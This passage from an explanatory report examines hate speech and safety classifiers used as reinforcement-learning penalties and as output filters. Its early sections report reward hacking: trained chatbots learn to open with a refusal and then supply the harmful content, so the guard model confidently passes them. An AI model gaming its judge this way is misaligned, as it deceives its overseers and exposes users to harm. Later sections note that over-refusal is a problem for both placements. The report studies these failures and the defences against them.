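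The repair searches inside the guard for a small set of components responsible for the shortcut and switches them off permanently, without retraining the rest. Across the seven guards that Feng and colleagues treated, it cut the average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%. Overall accuracy at detecting harm hardly changed, and the guards could still recognise real refusals. The repair worked much less well on the GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

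### Does an agent find the shortcut?

Feng and colleagues tested the guards only as classifiers, on responses they had edited themselves. They did not test whether an agent would learn to exploit the shortcut. It plausibly would, because chatbots with safety training already refuse often, and sampling could produce a reply that refuses and then complies anyway. The guard would score that reply well, and training would make it more common.

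Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide tentative direct evidence in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B with WildGuard's probability of harm as the penalty on harmful prompts. Two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3Guard, scored the replies but had no influence on training. In one run, replies that gpt-oss classified as harmful but WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all replies to harmful prompts. Most of the replies behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

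In the second run the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. Qwen3Guard detected no increase in either run and labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe. Nobody read the replies to check the labels. Both trained agents did worse than the original on StrongREJECT, a separate test of harmful compliance, but much better on HarmBench, another test.

Most of the experiments by Lee and colleagues used a different judge, a commercial classifier called Jev. In four of the runs on Llama, the reward was either based on Jev's probability of harm or on a hard label with a threshold of 0.5. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150–299, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts on replies to harmful prompts:

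| Reward | Harmful replies | Harmful replies that Jev confidently passed | Share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Hard label, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Hard label, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

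When the penalty was the classifier's probability, the agent became safer overall, even though the judge missed a growing share of the remaining harm. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 of these runs, and in seven of them it fell by more than chance would explain. When the penalty was the hard label, missed harm nearly doubled in one run and rose by more than half in the other. The agent's HarmBench score still improved, so the benchmark didn't show this increase.

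A hard label also gives the agent less to learn from. Lee and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt, and all eight got the same reward in 92% of cases with the hard label, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward used the classifier's probability. But the increase in missed harm was clear only on medical and mental-health prompts, where gpt-oss's ratings showed no significant change, and it may not apply to hate speech.

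### Limiting how far the agent moves

A stronger KL term is the easiest remedy to apply, but it doesn't improve the classifier. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, strengthening the KL term improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with a KL weight ten times as high and half the learning rate. Harmful replies ended at 5.9% in both of these runs, compared with 3% to 4% in the main runs. Harmful replies that the judge confidently missed ended at about 1.1%, between the 0.54% and 1.30% of the two main runs. The added restraint left in harmful replies that training against the judge could have removed, and it did not clearly reduce the ones the judge missed.

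Developers can't use the training classifier's score to decide when to stop training early, because the score keeps improving. The number of training steps doesn't show when to stop either. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded against one of Lee and colleagues' agents 3.3% of the time after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300. In another run, with a small chatbot as the judge, the rate went from 4.0% to 27.3% and then to 6.0%. The developer needs to test several saved versions of the agent with something other than the training classifier.

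### Using several classifiers

An agent that trains against two classifiers, with the higher of their scores as the penalty, has to get past both. This would help most if their mistakes were independent. On a set of 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently missed 30, and Llama Guard 3 missed about 11% at a comparable confidence level. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about three misses, but they shared 15. Adding the second classifier therefore cuts the confident misses from 30 to 15, and the agent is now penalized for the false positives of both classifiers.

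Even much stronger models may not help. Of ten replies that people labelled as harmful but Jev had confidently passed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The labels are uncertain, since the two annotators didn't agree on any of the ten. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which similarly found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it.

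Training the classifiers on different data probably matters more than adding more of them. Two classifiers trained on WildGuardMix would presumably share the refusal shortcut, but pairing one of them with a classifier trained on Aegis2 might catch replies that exploit it.

### Retraining the classifier on new replies

A developer can pause training, have people label a sample of the agent's latest replies, and retrain the classifier on them. A similar cycle made Dinan and colleagues' classifier much harder for people to fool.

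Gao and colleagues estimate the gain from their curve. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and each new proxy has the same a and b, adding up the rounds gives

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

The extra term, *b d* log *k*, grows slowly. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Retraining also doesn't recover the loss from noise, which is part of *a*. This calculation rests on assumptions that Gao and colleagues didn't test, and it must fail for very large *k*, because each round would then be too short for the curve to apply.

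The new labels have to come from outside the classifier, or it will learn its own mistakes again. They also have to cover the agent's current replies. A new version of Jev confidently missed 29 harmful responses on the same test, compared with 30 for the previous version, so an ordinary update may not remove the blind spot.

A program can do part of the searching. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, and an auditor that uses the reward model's internal activity to recognise replies that exploit those weaknesses. They report that an auditor trained on one kind of task also helps on others. For a hate penalty, someone would still have to confirm that the replies the auditor flags are hateful.

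### Removing irrelevant information from the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to build a reward model with fewer shortcuts to exploit. Their model compresses each reply into an internal summary S, and its training favours summaries with a high value of

I(S; preference) − γ I(S; reply)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. γ sets the strength of the compression. The summary should keep whatever predicts people's preferences and discard the rest, such as length when it is irrelevant.

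Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from the original agent's replies in the space of these summaries. Miao and colleagues penalize that distance, which leaves the agent freer in its choice of words than the usual KL term does. They also use it to measure the share of replies that are statistical outliers, and treat a rising share as a signal to stop training. They report better results than with a standard reward model, but GPT-4 judged both which replies were better and which ones exploited the reward.

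The method probably wouldn't remove the refusal shortcut. In WildGuardMix, refusal wording predicts a harmless label perfectly, so compression would likely keep it. A reply that opens with a refusal may not look like an outlier either, because the original agent's replies include many refusals. The developer also has to train a new reward model, losing the main convenience of reusing an existing classifier.

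### A held-out judge and human readers

A judge not used in training can reveal mistakes that the training classifier can't, as in the comparisons of toxicity rewards scored by a separate classifier. But it also misses some mistakes. The two judges in the Qwen3Guard experiment disagreed, which shows how much the result can depend on which one the developer picks. Lee and colleagues recommend using two judges. With Qwen3Guard alone, they would have found no sign of a problem in the WildGuard runs.

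Benchmark accuracy is a weak guarantee here too. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking, mostly in tasks such as programming. The best model classified 93% of the examples correctly, but the four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of tool use than on other material.

Human readers can correct a held-out judge that flags too many replies or too few. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 replies from the end of two runs. Of 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful", so Qwen3Guard had greatly overestimated the number of harmful replies. Among replies that both models called safe, an estimated 0.1% were harmful. Reading a sample from each group is more efficient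 than reading replies at random, because human labels add the most where the judges disagree.

The people also disagreed often. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.21 out of 1, and at least one of them called a third of those 60 replies harmful. A developer who relies on human checks for a hate penalty therefore needs several readers and a written definition of hate speech before training starts.

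## Should the classifier act in training, on the finished reply, or both?

A hate speech classifier can also work as an output filter, which checks each finished reply before the user sees it. If the reply scores above a threshold, the filter blocks it, and the user gets a refusal or a change of subject instead. A developer can use the same classifier as a training penalty, an output filter or both.

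### How the two placements differ

A penalty adds no computation after training, because the chatbot then runs without the classifier, whereas a filter has to score every reply.

Classifying a reply takes little time. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip designed to run small models alongside a large one. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that it would return a guard model's verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre processor. The B300 would therefore take about 40 milliseconds or less, which few users would notice. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the reply to end. If a chatbot takes ten seconds to write an answer, users can normally start reading almost at once, but a filter on finished replies makes them wait the full ten seconds.

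A filter is easier to correct than a training penalty. The developer can adjust the filter's threshold or replace its classifier without changing the chatbot, whereas correcting a penalty means retraining the chatbot and repeating the tests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes correcting filters trained on examples generated from a written list of harmful and harmless topics. In early experiments, the company reduced false positives by adding harmless topics that the previous version had tended to block and retraining the classifier.

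A filter can also log every reply it blocks, along with the classifier's score. A developer can then count how many blocked replies only mentioned a group by name. A penalty leaves no such record, because the agent stops writing those replies.

The penalty has an advantage over the filter when someone else obtains the model's weights, the parameters set in training. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, point out that anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can leave the filter off. (This Facebook team is not the group that measured the effects of detoxification on dialect.) The penalty's effect stays in the weights, but some hateful replies remain. In the four-class worked example, explicit hate still makes up 0.11% of replies after training, or about one in a thousand. Further training on hateful text could make such replies common again.

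### An experiment with both placements

Xu and colleagues tested classifiers both in training and on finished replies, using BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Facebook had trained it first on Reddit discussions and then on friendlier conversations written by crowd workers.

They first collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data by having crowd workers talk to chatbots and try to make them say something offensive. Dinan and colleagues had earlier paid people to fool a classifier instead. Each conversation had 14 turns. The workers marked every chatbot reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages, of which 5,080 conversations and 69,274 messages are for training.

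About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. The workers' offensive messages were mostly hate speech against groups, personal attacks, and insults without profanity. Chatbots gave an offensive reply to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. Many workers started by using swear words, which existing classifiers catch easily. When new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive subjects, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the chatbots wrote more.

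A classifier trained on these conversations as well as older data had an F1 score of 80.8 out of 100 on held-out attacks, while the best classifier trained without these conversations scored 61.5. A version that read only the latest message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from training on the attacks and only a little from reading the earlier conversation.

The two-stage system filters both the user's message and the chatbot's reply with a classifier. If the classifier flags either one, the chatbot asks whether the user wants to talk about something else and suggests one of 1,087 harmless topics.

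The "baked-in" model uses the classifier only to edit the training conversations. When the classifier flags a message or the human reply to it, a program replaces the reply with one that changes the subject in the same way. The chatbot then learns from the edited conversations by ordinary imitation. The classifier never scores the chatbot's own replies, so this isn't a classifier penalty, but it shows what happens when a developer trains a classifier's judgements into the weights.

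To test the systems against adversarial users, Xu and colleagues took 180 held-out conversations and had each system write the next reply. Three people judged each reply. For the test with ordinary users, other people compared pairs of friendly conversations and said which chatbot they would prefer to talk to for a long time.

| System | Safe replies to adversarial users | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in friendly chat |
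|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | | |
| Baked-in, standard classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Filter, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Baked-in, semi-supervised classifier | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Filter, semi-supervised classifier | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Filter, classifier trained on the new attacks | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |

The semi-supervised classifier also learned from text that an earlier classifier had labelled automatically.

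Filtering finished replies with the standard classifier gave 157 safe replies out of 180, while using it in training gave 136, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the semi-supervised classifier, the gap was only ten replies, which could be due to chance. The 94.4% in the last row doesn't show which placement is better, because nobody tried using that classifier in training.

The filter probably did better because it runs the classifier directly on the message and reply. A baked-in model has to predict from the conversation alone when to change the subject, and it can get this wrong even when the classifier would have been right.

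None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from an even split, so people in friendly conversations didn't noticeably mind the classifier in either place. The wording of the safe reply mattered more. When the baked-in model gave a fixed apology instead of suggesting a new topic, only 40% of people preferred it to plain BlenderBot.

The baked-in model changed the subject more often in rougher conversations, doing so in 66.1% of its replies to messages from Reddit. This lowered the share of replies that an older offensive-language classifier flagged from 10.0% to 0.9%. Xu and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how often the edited examples appeared in training, much like changing the weight of a penalty. When the examples appeared less often, the model changed the subject in only 12.6% of its replies, but the classifier flagged 5.6%. Some of the subject changes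 were appropriate, since many of the Reddit messages were offensive. Even so, over-refusal is a problem for this kind of training as well as for a penalty.

Even the filter trained on the new attacks missed some replies. In one, the chatbot was asked whether it had a least favourite country, and it said that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

### Stepping in before the reply is finished

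The simplest way to intervene while a chatbot is writing a reply is to forbid certain words. Xu and colleagues tried two lists of offensive words with BlenderBot. On the Reddit messages, the classifier flagged 10.0% of replies without a list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other. The chatbot could still write offensive replies using only permitted words.

A change of subject is safe but interrupts the conversation. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, let the agent try again on the same subject. Their defence works on a draft that the user never reads:

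1. A toxicity classifier, Toxic-bert, scores the draft. If the score is low, the agent sends it.
2. If the score is high, one program identifies the word in the draft that most affected the classifier's verdict.
3. Another program identifies the word in the user's message that did most to produce that word.
4. The agent hides the word in the user's message and writes a new reply.
5. The classifier scores the new reply, and the process repeats if necessary.

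The researchers tested this defence on 100 conversations in which a program tried to provoke the chatbot DialoGPT. The defence removed every toxic reply, according to Toxic-bert's scores. Hiding one word was enough against all but one type of attack, and against that one it worked about 90% of the time. The researchers also attacked the chatbot by hand, and one round of the defence cut toxic replies by 70%. Human raters found the defended chatbot's replies more relevant than replies that changed the subject, though they judged only 27 conversations for each method.

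The result depends heavily on which classifier scores the text. In a further test on about 100,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings, one round of the defence reduced GPT-2's toxic continuations by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, which also guided the defence. The reduction was 31% as measured by Perspective and 23% as measured by the safety classifier from Xu and colleagues.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may fail when no single word makes a reply toxic, as with calmly worded hate. It could also go wrong on harmless replies if the classifier wrongly treats a word like "gay" as toxic, because the agent might then mask that word in the user's message and answer as if the user hadn't written it.

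Rechecking a growing reply with an ordinary guard model takes time. If the guard starts again from the beginning every 32 tokens, it has to read 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming version that avoids this by labelling each new token as the chatbot writes it, without rereading the earlier ones. To prevent isolated false alarms, it flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

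To train the streaming version, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful reply first became harmful. They cut replies off at each token and had several language models finish them. They labeled a token unsafe if at least 85% of the completed replies were unsafe or controversial and a larger model also classified the text so far as unsafe. The second check was necessary because some models write harmful endings even to harmless beginnings.

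The guard is slightly less accurate when it works from a partial reply. The average F1 score on English replies fell from 83.7 to 81.8 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 83.9 to 81.1 for the largest. The average loss across the tests was about two points, but the smallest version lost ten points on RTP-LX, the multilingual set closest to hate speech. In 86% of 813 harmful replies, the guard first flagged a token in the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. A user may therefore read part of a hateful sentence before the guard stops it, unless the system holds back some text.

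The Qwen team combined the streaming guard with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens at a time. When the guard flags something, CARE discards the recent text, prompts the model to reflect on the problem and has it try again, up to five times. The team used the same chatbot, Qwen3-4B, as in its experiment with training rewards, and presumably the same test prompts, since the scores before any treatment are identical.

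| Mode | Method | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| Direct | Training with the hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% |
| Direct | Streaming guard and CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% |
| Thinking | None | 43.8% | 59.0% |
| Thinking | Training with the hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% |
| Thinking | Streaming guard and CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% |

Training and CARE worked about equally well for direct answers. When the model reasoned first, training did better, perhaps because harm is harder to locate in informal reasoning. CARE made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens for direct answers and 101 when the model reasoned first. Qwen3-235B rated replies higher with CARE, but it may just have given unsafe replies low marks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't test the two methods together.

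### Using one classifier twice

The four-class example shows why a filter adds little if it uses the same classifier as the penalty. The penalty is again set at λ/β = 4, and the filter blocks every reply that scores above 0.5. Each figure is a share of all the replies the agent writes.

| Use of the classifier | Hate that reaches users | Harmless mentions of a group that reach users | Replies blocked |
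|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Filter only | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Penalty only | 0.90% | 0.54% | 0% |
| Both | 0.80% | 0% | 0.64% |

Adding the filter to the trained agent removes the remaining explicit hate but not the implicit hate, which the classifier scores at only 0.10. The filter also blocks the few harmless mentions that remain after training.

The classifier catches 80% of the agent's hateful replies before training but only 12% afterwards, so testing the filter on the original agent would overstate its value for the trained one.

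The filter is still useful against users who look for the agent's weak points. If a user sends an unusual message that training never covered and the agent responds with a slur, a filter that uses the same classifier can block the slur.

### A differently built second classifier

Suppose the developer keeps the penalty but filters replies with a different classifier that also reads the user's message. This classifier catches 90% of explicit hate and 50% of implicit hate, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless mentions. The hate that reaches users falls to 0.41% of replies, about half the rate when the original classifier is used for both the penalty and the filter. Harmless mentions stay at 0.48% instead of disappearing.

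These numbers are invented, but the experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the idea. They also built a topic classifier that flags politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or dating, whether or not the text is offensive.

| Filter | Unsafe replies to adversarial users |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| Topic classifier | 26.7% |
| Standard safety classifier | 12.8% |
| Standard safety classifier and topic classifier | 7.8% |
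| Classifier trained on the new attacks | 5.6% |
| Classifier trained on the new attacks and topic classifier | 3.4% |

On its own, the topic classifier removed 41% of the unsafe replies. If it also removed 41% of those that the standard safety classifier missed, 7.6% would remain, and 7.8% actually did. For the classifier trained on the new attacks, the same calculation gives 3.3%, and the actual figure was 3.4%. The topic classifier's misses therefore seem almost independent of the safety classifiers' misses, though 180 replies are thin evidence. By contrast, the two guard models that Lee and colleagues compared shared far more misses than they would by chance.

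A classifier isn't a good choice just because it is independent. With both the topic classifier and the standard safety classifier in use, the chatbot changed the subject in 8.0% of its replies in friendly chat. A filter that blocks all talk of religion would have the same fault as Microsoft's Zo.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. One of its classifiers is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it processes a conversation. The probe needs very little extra computation because the chatbot has already computed those numbers. A separate classifier reads the text of the conversation.

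Every system was set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary user conversations, so none could look better just by blocking more. The probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the probe with a small separate classifier gave the best protection, beating a combination of separate classifiers that needed more computation. This is plausibly because a disguised request can mislead a classifier that reads the text but still leave a recognisable pattern inside the chatbot. Nobody has shown that this works as well for hate speech.

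### What developers do in practice

Large developers use both approaches. OpenAI's safe-completions reward for GPT-5 acts in training, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters around a chatbot already trained for safety. Manohararajah and Thangarasa include safety screening of prompts and replies among the common uses of small models that run alongside a large one.

Anthropic reports that its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* added about 1% to the computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Much of the saving in computing can come from its two-stage design, in which the classifier that uses more computing doesn't have to read every exchange.

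A classifier can produce fewer false positives without giving weaker protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that including the harmless topics in the training data improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because the classifier learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so Anthropic could set a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary users.

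### Harms that a hate speech detector doesn't cover

Neither placement helps with harms that the classifier wasn't built to detect. A convincing fraudulent email, encouragement to self-harm or instructions for making a weapon may contain no hostility towards any group, so a hate speech classifier would correctly give them low scores.

A penalty can even make such replies slightly more common. In the four-class example, suppose 0.5% of the agent's replies give dangerous instructions and score 0.02, like other replies without hate. After training, their share rises to 0.55%, because they gain some of the probability that the penalised replies lose.

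Offensive-language classifiers have the same gap. Xu and colleagues' safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of messages in conversations about the five sensitive topics. Most of the others were presumably inoffensive, so the low figure doesn't imply many errors. But the classifier would also pass dangerous medical advice if the chatbot worded it politely.

A developer who uses a hate speech classifier as the training penalty could therefore filter finished replies with a guard model. The guard model would cover many of the other harms and, because it is built differently, might also catch some of the hate speech that remains after training.
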